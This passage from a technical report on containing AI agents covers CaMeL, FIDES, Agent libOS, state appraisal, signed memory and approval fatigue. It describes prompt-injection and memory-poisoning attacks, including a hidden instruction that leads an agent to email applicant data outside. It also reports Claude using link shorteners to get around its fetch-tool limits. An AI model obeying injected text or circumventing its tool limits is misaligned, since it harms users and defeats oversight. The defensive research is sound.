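A system can also carry untrusted text over and keep it away from the model that chooses the actions. CaMeL, a design from 2025, does this with two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

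1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside data, and writes a Python program that lists the steps.
2. The program calls the tools and stores their results in variables, which the privileged model never reads.
3. If a step requires understanding untrusted text, such as summarizing an email, a second, quarantined model does it. This model has no access to tools.
4. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks the security policy before each tool call.

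An instruction hidden in an email can distort the summary of that email, but it can't add a step to the program. It can influence which branch the program takes if the privileged model wrote a step such as "if the email mentions a meeting, open the calendar". The privileged model fixes the branches before the program reads any email.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, while keeping task performance comparable. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop in performance on AssetOpsBench, where several agents work together on industrial maintenance tasks. Giving each agent CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures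 occurred because the privileged model had to settle on a plan before the tools returned any results, whereas an ordinary agent can add a step when a result requires one.

This drawback matters a great deal for the running example. Debugging mostly means deciding what to do next based on the last error message, and a program written in advance can't anticipate every error.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes text to another. In their test, a user asked a group of three agents, each using CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction, but it didn't affect the first two agents because they handled it as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its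 privileged model read the hidden instruction, and the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

They call this boundary laundering. A summary that opens a new session can fail in the same way, because the new agent may read its predecessor's text as an instruction from its user. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into instructions and variables. The instructions must not depend on any tool's output. The receiving agent's privileged model can refer to the variables by name but can't read them, and the variables keep the record of where they came from.

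On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had CaMeL, and zero with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, switching from separate CaMeL agents to multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by another 3.2 points, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models. Like CaMeL, multi-CaMeL can miss a dependency when untrusted data determines which branch runs, and may then label an untrusted value as trusted.

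### How FIDES hides only what it must

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, lets the model plan as it goes. If part of a tool's result would make the label of the model's context more restrictive, FIDES puts that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model sees the rest of the result. In a list of emails, for example, the model might see a trusted date next to a variable that stands for the untrusted text.

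The planning model can pass a variable to another tool without reading it. To send three emails to a colleague, it needs only the colleague's name and the name of the variable that holds the emails. To summarize the emails, it calls an isolated model, which puts the summary in a new variable with the same restrictions. If the planning model has to read a variable's contents itself, it can open the variable, and its context then takes on the variable's label.

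The table below shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack. The basic agent reads everything directly.

| Type of task | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
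| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent. With checks, no attack on either agent succeeded in a way that broke the policy. Labels alone were enough to stop these attacks, but they halved the number of completed tasks. Hiding data in variables recovered some of those tasks. FIDES did worse on travel tasks, where the policy allowed many tools even in an untrusted context and GPT-4o had trouble using variables correctly. With o1, a stronger model of the time, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic agent with checks rose from 8 points to 16. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably lose fewer tasks.

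The security result depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels covered every attack in it. An operator doesn't have a list of attacks to work from, and has to decide in advance whether to trust, say, the name of a file that a colleague shared.

FIDES also allows a small leak, because someone who can see which tools the agent calls may be able to infer something about the private data that led to those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret.

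### One-time release in Agent libOS

Agent libOS, the system that applies the intersection rule to grants, checks the data an agent sends out rather than hiding data from the model, so untrusted text may still change the agent's plans. An action that sends data out must pass this check, called data-flow admission, and a separate check on whether the agent may perform the operation at all.

The operator keeps a list of destinations, with the most sensitive data that each may receive. A destination that isn't on the list can receive only data of normal sensitivity, and the model can't declare a destination trusted. Before sending anything, Agent libOS checks that

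FlowAdmit = sources ∧ labels ∧ (clearance ∨ release) ∧ integrity.

| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| Sources | The recorded sources of the data are the actual ones |
| Labels | The label correctly combines the labels of those sources |
| Clearance | The destination may receive data with this label |
| Release | A person has approved sending this particular data there once |
| Integrity | The data is trustworthy enough for this operation |

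Suppose the developer wants to report a fault to the library's maintainers, and the report quotes two lines of the private configuration file. The operator's list requires a person's approval before such data goes to the maintainers' site. Agent libOS prompts the developer for approval and records the answer as a release. The release applies to one agent, one operation, one destination and the exact text, which Agent libOS identifies by a hash. It also records the versions of the source files, the labels, the task's ceiling and a deadline. If the agent rewords the report or someone edits the configuration file, the release no longer matches.

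Sending the report uses up the release. After a crash, Agent libOS handles the release by the same rules as a one-time grant. The agent can't pass the release to a child agent. Messages between agents on the system keep their labels, so an agent can't remove a label by handing the data to another agent.

A release doesn't change the label on the original data, so the next report that quotes the file needs a new release. A release also affects only secrecy, so it can't make a stranger's text acceptable for an operation that requires trustworthy data. Permanently lowering a label takes a separate administrative permission, which the operator has to grant and the model can't request through its standard tools.

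Zhang has not tested Agent libOS on AgentDojo, so we can't compare how much it reduces the number of completed tasks with how much FIDES does. Agent libOS never drops a label on the grounds that the model seems to have ignored part of its context, so its labels are at least as strict as those of the basic agent in the table.

### Do labels accumulate until the agent can do nothing?

The obvious objection is that an agent's secrecy level can only rise and its trust level can only fall, so one comment from a stranger in the first hour of a three-day run would leave the agent untrusted for the rest of the run. The problem can arise even in short tasks, as the basic agent's fall from 93 to 20 per cent on Slack tasks shows. There are three main replies.

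One approach is to keep contexts narrow, so that a label applies to less. FIDES does this with variables. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that works out which messages influenced a reply, generates the reply again from those messages alone, and gives it only their labels. If the harness saved a checkpoint before the agent read a private file, rolling back to it legitimately lowers the secrecy of the agent's context, because the restored context doesn't contain the file. The harness has to save the labels with the checkpoint, and any notes or files outside the recovery boundary may still contain the secret. A rollback also discards all the agent's later work, so it is better to have a separate agent read the private file and return only the facts the first agent needs.

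Narrow contexts work well when the agent can choose its actions without reading the restricted data. Costa and colleagues counted 95 per cent of the office tasks in AgentDojo as meeting this condition, but only about 56 per cent of the banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. In the running example, the agent needs the details in the bug report to fix the bug, but it doesn't need the database password, so it can avoid the secrecy label.

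The second reply is to let only structured outputs through. If the agent must check whether any email contains a meeting request, FIDES can have the isolated model answer yes or no. The planning model then reads one bit of untrusted information, which is too little to contain an instruction. An operator's policy can accept such an answer where it would reject free text. Lampson's restricted bill uses the same idea. In the running example, the isolated model could read the strangers' comments and pick the affected library version from a fixed list.

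An attacker can still choose the answer, and could steer the agent towards an old version with a known flaw if the list includes one. Several answers can also add up to more information than the policy is meant to allow. A random password of 12 letters and digits contains about 71 bits, so 72 yes-or-no answers are enough to convey it. FIDES gives two combined yes-or-no answers the same type label as one, so the operator would have to keep a separate count. Costa and colleagues left fixed output formats out of their AgentDojo tests, so their results don't show how many more tasks an agent could complete with such formats.

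The third reply is human release, as in Agent libOS or the approvals that Meta recommends. It can let a task continue when the first two can't, but it depends on the person's attention. Meta warns that users may approve requests without thinking, as do Costa and colleagues. Human release works best when the request is small and easy to check. The developer can judge in seconds whether the agent should download a particular version of a package, but would have to read the whole code change to make an equally informed decision about the deployment.

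## Can the receiving environment check an agent's state?

Labels and grants are only as reliable as the environment that recorded them. When the developer moves the coding agent from a laptop to a company server, the server receives files, notes and a conversation that someone could have altered on the laptop. The company needs a way to check this state before giving the agent any access. Researchers worked on the same problem in the 1990s for programs that moved between computers with different owners.

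### Mobile agents and the limits of signing

A mobile agent is a program that can stop on one computer, move to another with its code and state, and continue there. Sending a program to search a large database, for example, can use less bandwidth than sending the data to the program. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes systems that moved different amounts of state. IBM's Aglets carried the values of a program's variables but not its position in the code, whereas Sumatra could move a running thread.

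Farmer, Guttman and Swarup (1996), in *Security for Mobile Agents*, point out that an agent's state can change for the worse as it passes through machines that are not equally trustworthy. In their example, a customer's agent compares fares on United's and American's servers, visiting United first. American's server could then raise United's fare in the agent's memory. United's server could change the number of seats to reserve from two to 100, so that if American is cheaper, the agent reserves 100 seats there. American's flight would then look full, and later customers would have to book with United.

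Both attacks leave the agent's code intact. So does an attack on an agent that collects information from an untrusted machine and brings it home. The agent's state includes the addresses of both machines. If the untrusted machine swaps the addresses and sends the agent back to the start of its program, the agent collects information about its home machine and delivers it to the attacker.

A digital signature lets anyone check that data hasn't changed since the holder of a private key signed it. The agent's author can sign its code, and the customer can sign anything that stays fixed, such as the number of seats. But as Farmer, Guttman and Swarup note in *Trust Management for Mobile Agents*, state that changes during execution can't be signed this way. For example, neither the author nor the customer can sign the fares in advance, because the agent hasn't collected them yet. The agent can't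 safely sign its own state along the way either, because it would have to carry a private key, which any host running the agent could read.

Each host can sign the results it adds. If United signs its fare, American can't change the fare without invalidating the signature. This protects results from changes by later hosts, but a host can still sign something false.

### State appraisal

Farmer and colleagues proposed state appraisal to deal with the parts of the state that nobody can sign in advance. It works as follows:

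1. The agent's author writes an appraisal function, a small program that tests the agent's state. The owner can add another, for instance to limit spending.
2. The author and the owner sign the agent's code together with these functions, so a host along the way can't change the tests unnoticed.
3. When the agent arrives, the new host checks the signatures and runs the functions on the current state.
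4. The functions return the permissions that an agent in this state may request.
5. The host applies its own policy and decides which of those permissions to grant.

An invariant is a condition that must hold in every legitimate state. If the state violates one, the agent gets no permissions. The functions can also contain conditions that only reduce the agent's permissions.

Suppose the customer has signed an order for two seats and wants to spend at most $800. The agent arrives at a travel agency's host, whose policy allows it to search for flights and reserve seats. Let *N* be the number of seats in the signed order, *n* the number the agent is about to reserve, *p* the fare it has chosen, and *f*<sub>U</sub> and *f*<sub>A</sub> the fares it has recorded for United and American. The author's function tests two invariants:

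*n* = *N* and *p* = min(*f*<sub>U</sub>, *f*<sub>A</sub>).

The owner's function allows a reservation only if *n* × *p* ≤ $800.

| State on arrival | Result of the tests | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seats; United $310, American $340; chosen fare $310 | All pass | Search, reserve |
| 100 seats; United $310, American $340; chosen fare $310 | *n* ≠ *N* | None |
| 2 seats; United $450, American $480; chosen fare $450 | Total of $900 is over the limit | Search |
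| 2 seats; United's fare altered from $310 to $360, American $340; chosen fare $340 | All pass | Search, reserve |

The last row is an attack that the tests miss, because $360 is a perfectly believable fare. A signature from United would expose it.

Appraisal can also give an agent more access when its state justifies it. The agent that collects information needs only ordinary privileges on the untrusted machine, but it needs permission to write to a protected database when it gets home. Its appraisal function can return that permission only when the agent's state shows that it has finished collecting.

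Jansen and Karygiannis doubted how well state appraisal would work in practice. Whoever writes the test has to predict harmful changes before the agent leaves, and an agent can have a great many possible states. Obvious attacks are easy to test for, but subtle ones are much harder to foresee. They add that the method's developers accepted that a test may not always distinguish a normal result from a deceptive one. NIST withdrew their guide in 2018 because technology had become much more complex, and this difficulty has grown since.

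### Path histories

A host can also consider where an agent has been. In a path history, each host adds a signed entry that names itself and the next host. The signature also covers the previous entry:

*e*<sub>*i*</sub> = Sign<sub>*i*</sub>(host<sub>*i*</sub>, host<sub>*i*+1</sub>, *e*<sub>*i*−1</sub>).

The receiving host checks the signatures and decides whether it trusts every host on the list. It can then reject an agent or limit the resources the agent may use. In the running example, the company could accept agents from a developer's laptop but refuse them access to customer records.

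According to Jansen and Karygiannis, a path history deters a host from tampering with the agent, because the host can't later deny that the agent was there, but it doesn't prevent tampering. Checking the history takes longer as the path grows.

For a language-model agent, a list of the hosts it has run on leaves out the most important part of its history, the sources of what it has read. The coding agent may have spent its whole run on one trusted laptop and still have read a stranger's comments there. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives an example of a record that covers sources for a single memory. The signed entry would link the memory to the user's original intent, the step in the agent's plan, the tool call that produced the content and the permission to store it.

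### What signatures and rules can check today

Current systems can run many of the simpler tests automatically. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes a protocol for moving an agent to a different model, harness or machine. Before changing anything at the destination, the protocol checks the saved state's format, content hashes, recorded ancestry and version, as well as the capabilities the agent needs. *ClawMMU* (2026) compares restored labels with counters stored outside the checkpoint, so an old checkpoint can't make an outdated label valid again.

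Inspect will not restore programs marked to run with their owner's privileges, which is also a simple form of state appraisal. The table shows how much such tests could check in the running example.

| Part of the state | What a rule can test | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace files | Whether they match a known version or have forbidden privileges | Harmful code in the agent's own edits |
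| Framework records | Format, version and order of steps | A false test result in the correct format |
| Grants | Whether each one is still in force | Harmful use of a valid grant |
| Notes and conversation | Who signed each entry, and whether it has changed | False statements and disguised instructions |
| Process memory | Whether it has changed since the checkpoint | Anything harmful that was already there |

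A signature on the whole checkpoint would stop someone from altering it in storage or on the way to the server. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested this kind of protection on user requirements passed from one agent to others. A lead agent extracted the requirements into a list, and ordinary code signed it. When the researchers altered a requirement in transit, the agents violated the original requirement 79.2% of the time if the list was unsigned and never if it was signed.

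The signature didn't help if the list was wrong before the code signed it. One line of malicious text added before signing raised the share of runs with an unsafe final decision from 14.6 to 37.5 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 16.7 to 97.2 per cent for gemma-4-12b. In every unsafe run under this attack, the list was already corrupt when the code signed it. These are small models, and stronger ones might resist the text better, but the signature would be equally valid whether or not they did.

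Studies of agent memory show the same limit. *SMSR* (2026) describes a filter that rejects unsigned memories. The filter stopped every attack that relied on unsigned memories, including one designed to evade a content-based filter. Harmful memories with a valid signature still reached the model, and 93 to 100 per cent of those attacks succeeded. A further defence, which used random samples of the retrieved memories, reduced the success rate to about 38 per cent when there was one harmful entry. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) explains how an attacker could get a valid signature, for instance by hijacking a plugin that is allowed to write to memory.

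An agent can sign harmful text itself, so an attacker may not need to hijack anything. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) tested a case in which an agent summarizes an untrusted document, stores the summary under its own signature and relies on it in a later session. A system that checked only signatures let the agent take the harmful action. Their own system also records which earlier entries influenced each new one, and it blocks sensitive actions that depend on untrusted earlier entries. In scripted tests, it blocked this attack and two other types of attack.

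Such a record is only as reliable as the system's estimate of influence. Suppose the estimate is 0.9 for the first summary and falls by 30 per cent each time the system summarises the previous summary. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.22. A system that ignores links below 0.3 would lose track of the untrusted source at that point.

A more basic limitation of scanning the text is that a false memory may contain no commands or suspicious wording. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) gives the example of a planted memory that states the wrong number of Spotify playlists for a user. A scanner can't detect the error unless it already has the correct number. In the running example, a false note that an old version of the library is safe could do real damage and look just like a correct note.

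### Why a classifier should be able to object but not approve

A classifier is a model trained to sort inputs into categories, such as suspicious and ordinary text. It can catch some attacks that fixed rules miss, but it can also be wrong, and an attacker may write text to fool it. Agent libOS therefore limits what an optional classifier can do. The classifier is off by default, and Zhang describes it as a source of fallible evidence.

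The classifier reports findings from a fixed list, with its confidence and whether the input is unlike its training data. The format has no general field for "allow" or "deny". In one mode, Agent libOS can automatically approve certain low-risk operations, such as reading a file or comparing two versions, when every fixed condition already holds. A finding can block this approval or send the request to a person, but it can't supply a missing grant, raise the agent's ceiling or change a label.

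In simplified form, the rule for automatic approval is

Auto = *R* ∧ ¬*F*,

where *R* means that all the fixed conditions hold and *F* means that the classifier has raised an objection. Whatever the classifier reports, automatic approval is impossible unless *R* is true. If an attacker fools the classifier into missing a harmful note, the agent gets no more access than it would have had without a classifier. If the classifier could grant permissions, the same mistake could give the attacker new access.

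A false alarm takes up some of a person's time. The classifier can't issue a final refusal on its own, so an attacker can't permanently stop legitimate work just by planting suspicious-looking text. But too many false alarms would make people more likely to approve requests without thinking.

Chen and colleagues' results support keeping the decisive checks in ordinary code where possible. On the same runs with Qwen3-8B, a rule-based check caught 78.7 per cent of the decisions that violated a requirement, and a language-model checker caught 59.0 per cent. The rules had an advantage because the tasks had exact answers, which free text in a memory usually lacks.

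Stricter rules can also block harmless requests. Chen and colleagues tested an extra check that ran before signing. It blocked all the malicious lines described above, although they had derived its word lists from the same attack templates. It also blocked between 11.1 and 45.8 per cent of harmless requests, depending on the model. An operator who applied a check like this to every restore would need to have a person review the blocked ones or start those agents fresh.

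### Inspecting a suspect copy

If the checks raise suspicion, the operator can restore a copy of the agent in a stricter environment and study it there. Kubernetes can make the copy with forensic container checkpointing, which was introduced as an experimental feature (Kubernetes, 2022) and has been on by default since version 1.30.

An administrator requests a checkpoint from the Kubernetes software on the relevant machine, and CRIU copies the container without shutting it down or notifying its programs. Kubernetes' *KEP-2008*, the design document for this feature, describes restoring the copy in a sandbox outside Kubernetes, where an attacker who controls the original can't observe the investigation. Investigators can restore the same copy several times and try something different each time.

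The checkpoint contains the container's processes and their memory, the files that have changed since its original image, and information about its configuration. In Kubernetes' *Forensic container analysis* (2023), CRIU froze a small container's processes for about 0.12 seconds and produced an 8.6-megabyte checkpoint, almost all of it memory.

A checkpoint's memory can reveal an attack that leaves nothing on disk. In *Investigating Security Incidents with Forensic Snapshots in Kubernetes*, Goldoni and Stoyanov present three checkpoints taken two seconds apart during an attack on a web application. The first shows a network lookup with the attacker's command attached, the second a command shell, and the third that shell listing all the files on the system. A single checkpoint could have missed most of this sequence.

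The feature copies only one container, so it doesn't save the conversation if the harness runs elsewhere. Kubernetes' *KEP-5823* (2026) describes planned experimental support for saving a whole Pod, which would help when the harness and the tools run in separate containers of the same Pod.

Investigators can read the files, memory and conversation without running the agent. To see how it behaves, they have to connect it to its language model. To prevent a leak like the one in Cowork, this connection should go through a proxy that accepts only the investigation's credentials. The rest of the network should stay closed, with imitation versions of services such as staging. The agent may still act differently from the original because the model's replies vary, so good behaviour in quarantine is weak evidence that the agent is safe to release.

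The original also remains a danger while it runs. If the coding agent may be leaking data, the developer should cut its network access as soon as the copy is complete, or sooner if stopping the leak matters more than preserving the evidence.

The investigation also creates new copies of any secrets in the agent's memory. In the Kubernetes demonstration, a plain text search of the saved memory found a secret that the tester had stored there. The secret was also in a saved log file, because the tester had submitted it as part of a web address. Unpacking the checkpoint creates another copy, as does converting it for a debugger.

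Kubernetes doesn't delete old checkpoints itself, so they can remain for a long time unless an administrator removes them or installs separate software to do it. A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, *Protecting Sensitive Data in Container Checkpoints* (2023), proposed that CRIU encrypt its files with a public key, so that the machine making the copy doesn't need the private key that opens it. Investigators still have to decrypt the files to study them and may need to keep them as evidence for months, so the developer should first replace any credentials they contain.

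## How does convenience weaken isolation?

Replacing credentials, checking restored state and approving releases all take time, so a developer who wants a bug fixed today has a reason to skip them. If every change to the agent's limits requires a restart, the developer has a reason to avoid those changes too. The developer can instead grant every permission at the outset, approve requests without reading them, or reuse one environment for every task. The agent is then still nominally contained, but it can reach far more than any one task needs.

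### What a restart costs

Suppose the developer changes the agent's limits twelve times a day, and each change takes 90 seconds because the sandbox has to start, packages have to load and the test server has to restart. That adds up to 18 minutes a day, compared with 24 seconds if each change takes 2 seconds. These figures are illustrative, though restoring a virtual machine took between 0.4 and 2.6 seconds in the DeltaBox tests.

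Granting every permission in the morning avoids even the 24 seconds, and on most days nothing goes wrong. But if the agent needs permission to deploy for only 10 minutes of an eight-hour day, that permission lasts 48 times as long as necessary. An attacker could use it through a prompt injection at any point in those eight hours.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principles of least privilege and psychological acceptability. Under the second, a protection mechanism should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. It should also match their own idea of what they want to protect, because people make mistakes when they have to translate their goals into an unfamiliar form. The two principles are in tension for agents, because least privilege calls for frequent changes to an agent's limits, and people will put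 up with frequent changes only if each one takes little effort.

A fast restore shortens the wait for each change, but not the time spent deciding on it. If the developer also spends 15 seconds deciding on each change, the daily total is 21 minutes with the slower system and 3 minutes 24 seconds with the faster one. Decisions take up almost nine tenths of the faster system's total. Faster changes may also lead the developer to make more of them, which would mean more decisions.

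### Approval fatigue

People who get many permission requests in a row tend to stop paying attention to them, an effect known as approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that someone using an agent is trying to get their own work done while also judging whether each step is accurate, safe and likely to have side effects.

Anthropic reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Its usage data showed that people approved about 93 per cent of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. However, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them before it started work. Either they read plans more closely than single commands, or the plans need changing more often.

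The same announcement reports an experiment that tests attention more directly. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, though part of the fall could reflect which testers were still working by then. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated alternative. But even if real developers refused three times as often, they would miss more than half of such commands.

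Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so warning people about the risks may not help much. The survey can't establish why, but heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

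Some users turn off permission requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had enabled automatic approval. These users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

In 31 of the reports, the request lacked information the user needed. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script. The user wants to know whether the agent will delete files or send data out, but the harness displays a command. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this mismatch.

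### Ways to ask less often

A sandbox can replace many permission requests with a fixed limit on what any command can do. Anthropic added one to Claude Code that let the agent write inside the workspace and blocked the network by default. Permission requests then fell by 84 per cent, because the agent no longer had to ask before each harmless command.

The 84 per cent figure measures interruptions and is not a direct measure of safety. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. In the running example, the developer has to configure access to the package registry and later the staging service. A tired developer may allow access to the whole network instead, which still avoids permission requests but removes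 the protection that justified dropping them.

Standing rules are another way to reduce the number of requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually, a second relied on a model to review the actions, and a third set rules in advance. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four plain-language categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

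The group that set rules blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, by 20.1 percentage points compared with individual approval and 14.5 points compared with the model. This happened even though psychological acceptability would predict better decisions, since the categories were much closer to people's own concerns than shell commands are. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

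This complicates the idea that people would read requests if there were fewer of them. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the study provides little evidence about how a developer would treat the two hundredth. It suggests that people judge an action by whether it seems acceptable in itself rather than by whether the task requires it. A fixed limit on the task would have stopped those actions without relying on that judgement.

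A classifier can also answer requests in the user's place. Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, sends riskier actions to a classifier that allows or blocks them. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that it allowed. In an earlier evaluation on real work, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and allowed 17 per cent of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

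In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to, for instance because the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic writes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

The classifier in auto mode can approve actions, unlike the one in Agent libOS, so a mistake may let a harmful action through. Anthropic recommends using auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox. For office workers, who can't be expected to judge shell commands, Anthropic prefers a limit that is always on and can't be removed with a click.

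### Approvals that outlast their task

Storing an approval saves the user from answering the same request twice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, examined how eight coding agents do this. Four of them turn an approval into a rule that can apply again in later tasks, but the rules vary widely in what they cover. Suppose the developer approves the command "git push origin main":

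| Agent | What the stored rule matches | What it could cover in this example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | The exact command, within the same project | Only "git push origin main" |
| Codex | The opening words of the command | Other commands that start with "git push" |
| Gemini CLI | The program that the command runs | Any Git command |
| Goose | The name of the tool | Any use of the tool that ran the command |

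A broader approval rule reduces the number of permission requests but allows more actions that the developer never considered. Even the narrowest rule can become outdated when the files the approved command depends on change. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, approvals left over from earlier, harmless work raised the success rate of attacks by up to 35.1 percentage points.

Users also write broad rules themselves. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that allows shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or Node program, which Anthropic notes is nearly the same as letting it run anything.

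When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code suspends the rules it recognizes as this broad and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Otherwise, the broad rules would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. The result resembles the intersection rule, but the broad rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

### Persistent machines and restarts

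Several companies now sell environments that let users continue their work instead of starting over. Their documentation describes what these environments offer but doesn't show how well they isolate an agent.

Sprites provides cloud machines whose files survive every pause automatically. According to Sprites' *Checkpoints*, a user can also save a checkpoint of the disk, including installed packages and databases. The checkpoint leaves out running programs, memory and open connections. Restoring it restarts the machine and ends active sessions. Programs registered as services then start again from their definitions on disk, but a test server that the agent started manually does not.

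The design of Sprites makes it easy for old state to stay within the agent's reach. The last five checkpoints appear as read-only folders inside the machine, so users can compare versions without restoring one. If the developer deletes a file of passwords from the workspace, the agent could still read it in one of those folders. Programs inside the machine, including the agent, can also create and restore checkpoints without outside approval, so an agent could bring back an older version of a settings file that the developer had tightened. Sprites advises users to delete old checkpoints periodically, but only as a way to stop old state from piling up, and users have to do this themselves.

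Using one machine for everything creates another risk, with or without checkpoints. If the developer uses the bug-fixing machine the following week to analyse customer records, the registry will still be open, the deploy command will still be approved in the settings, and the old agent's notes may still contain text written by a stranger. The machine then has private records, untrusted text and a way to send data out, although neither task needed all three.

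Other designs treat the sandbox as replaceable and keep state elsewhere. QCon AI's *Beyond the Sandbox* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, describes a system at the design-software company Figma that replaces unhealthy sandboxes. The conversation history, the connection, the harness's session and the sandbox have different owners and lifetimes. Figma keeps a stock of sandboxes already running, which cut the time to provide one by 90 per cent. If starting the sandbox accounts for the whole delay in the example, the same cut would shorten each 90-second restart to 9 seconds, for a total of less than two minutes a day.

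InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) reports that developers can move work from a laptop to a small virtual machine on Docker's servers and run an agent there with the same commands. This makes the move much easier, but the agent may not have access to the same resources in both places.

Android phones have handled permission changes on a large scale for years, and they restart an app only when its permissions are tightened. When a user grants an app access to the camera, the app keeps running. When the user later withdraws that access in the settings, Android ends the app's process, according to its developer documentation. This closes whatever the process had open and clears its memory, so Android doesn't have to search the running app for anything left over from the old permission.

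Users tolerate this because the restart barely disrupts them. Android may end any background app when memory runs short, so Google advises developers in its documentation to save enough to return the user to roughly the same place. Android also offers permissions that last for a single use of the app, and it withdraws sensitive permissions from apps unused for a few months. Both reduce the need for users to remember what they once allowed. But revoking a permission doesn't delete what the app has already copied, so contacts it saved in its own files or sent to a server stay there.

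An agent's containment could follow Android's pattern, loosening instantly but requiring a quick restart to tighten. But this makes loosening easier than tightening, and loosening is riskier for an agent that has read untrusted text. A camera app asks for access to do something the user has just requested, whereas an agent may ask because of a sentence in a stranger's comment.

### Tightening at a known cost

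An organization can decide that a limit is worth the inconvenience. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In some cases it submitted a sensitive form, and in others it used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its page-fetching tool. The company judged that the cases it had found did little real harm. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company still cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

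Testing on a saved or simulated website is safer, but it limits what the evaluations can measure because the site won't change, fail or behave unexpectedly as the real web does. Anthropic could have kept access to the real web and had staff approve each request, but the company's own data on approvals shows that this would have provided little protection.

Anthropic had accepted this kind of disruption before. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September that the company had also reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work. One of the incidents behind these measures happened because an outside company's misconfigured test environment allowed internet access.

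A blanket limit like this creates no requests for people to approve without checking, and one tester in a hurry can't lift it. It suits a company that can postpone some tests, but a developer with a bug to fix can't cut off the package registry for a month and needs a limit that changes with the task.

### What faster restores change

A quick restore removes developers' best reason for granting an agent all its access in the morning. It also makes it practical to give each task its own environment, and to restart an agent without losing a day's work if it has behaved suspiciously. None of the studies above tested whether developers grant less access when changes are faster. Access is most likely to shrink where the system makes the change itself, for example by ending a permission when the tests pass, because the developer doesn't have to wait or make a decision.

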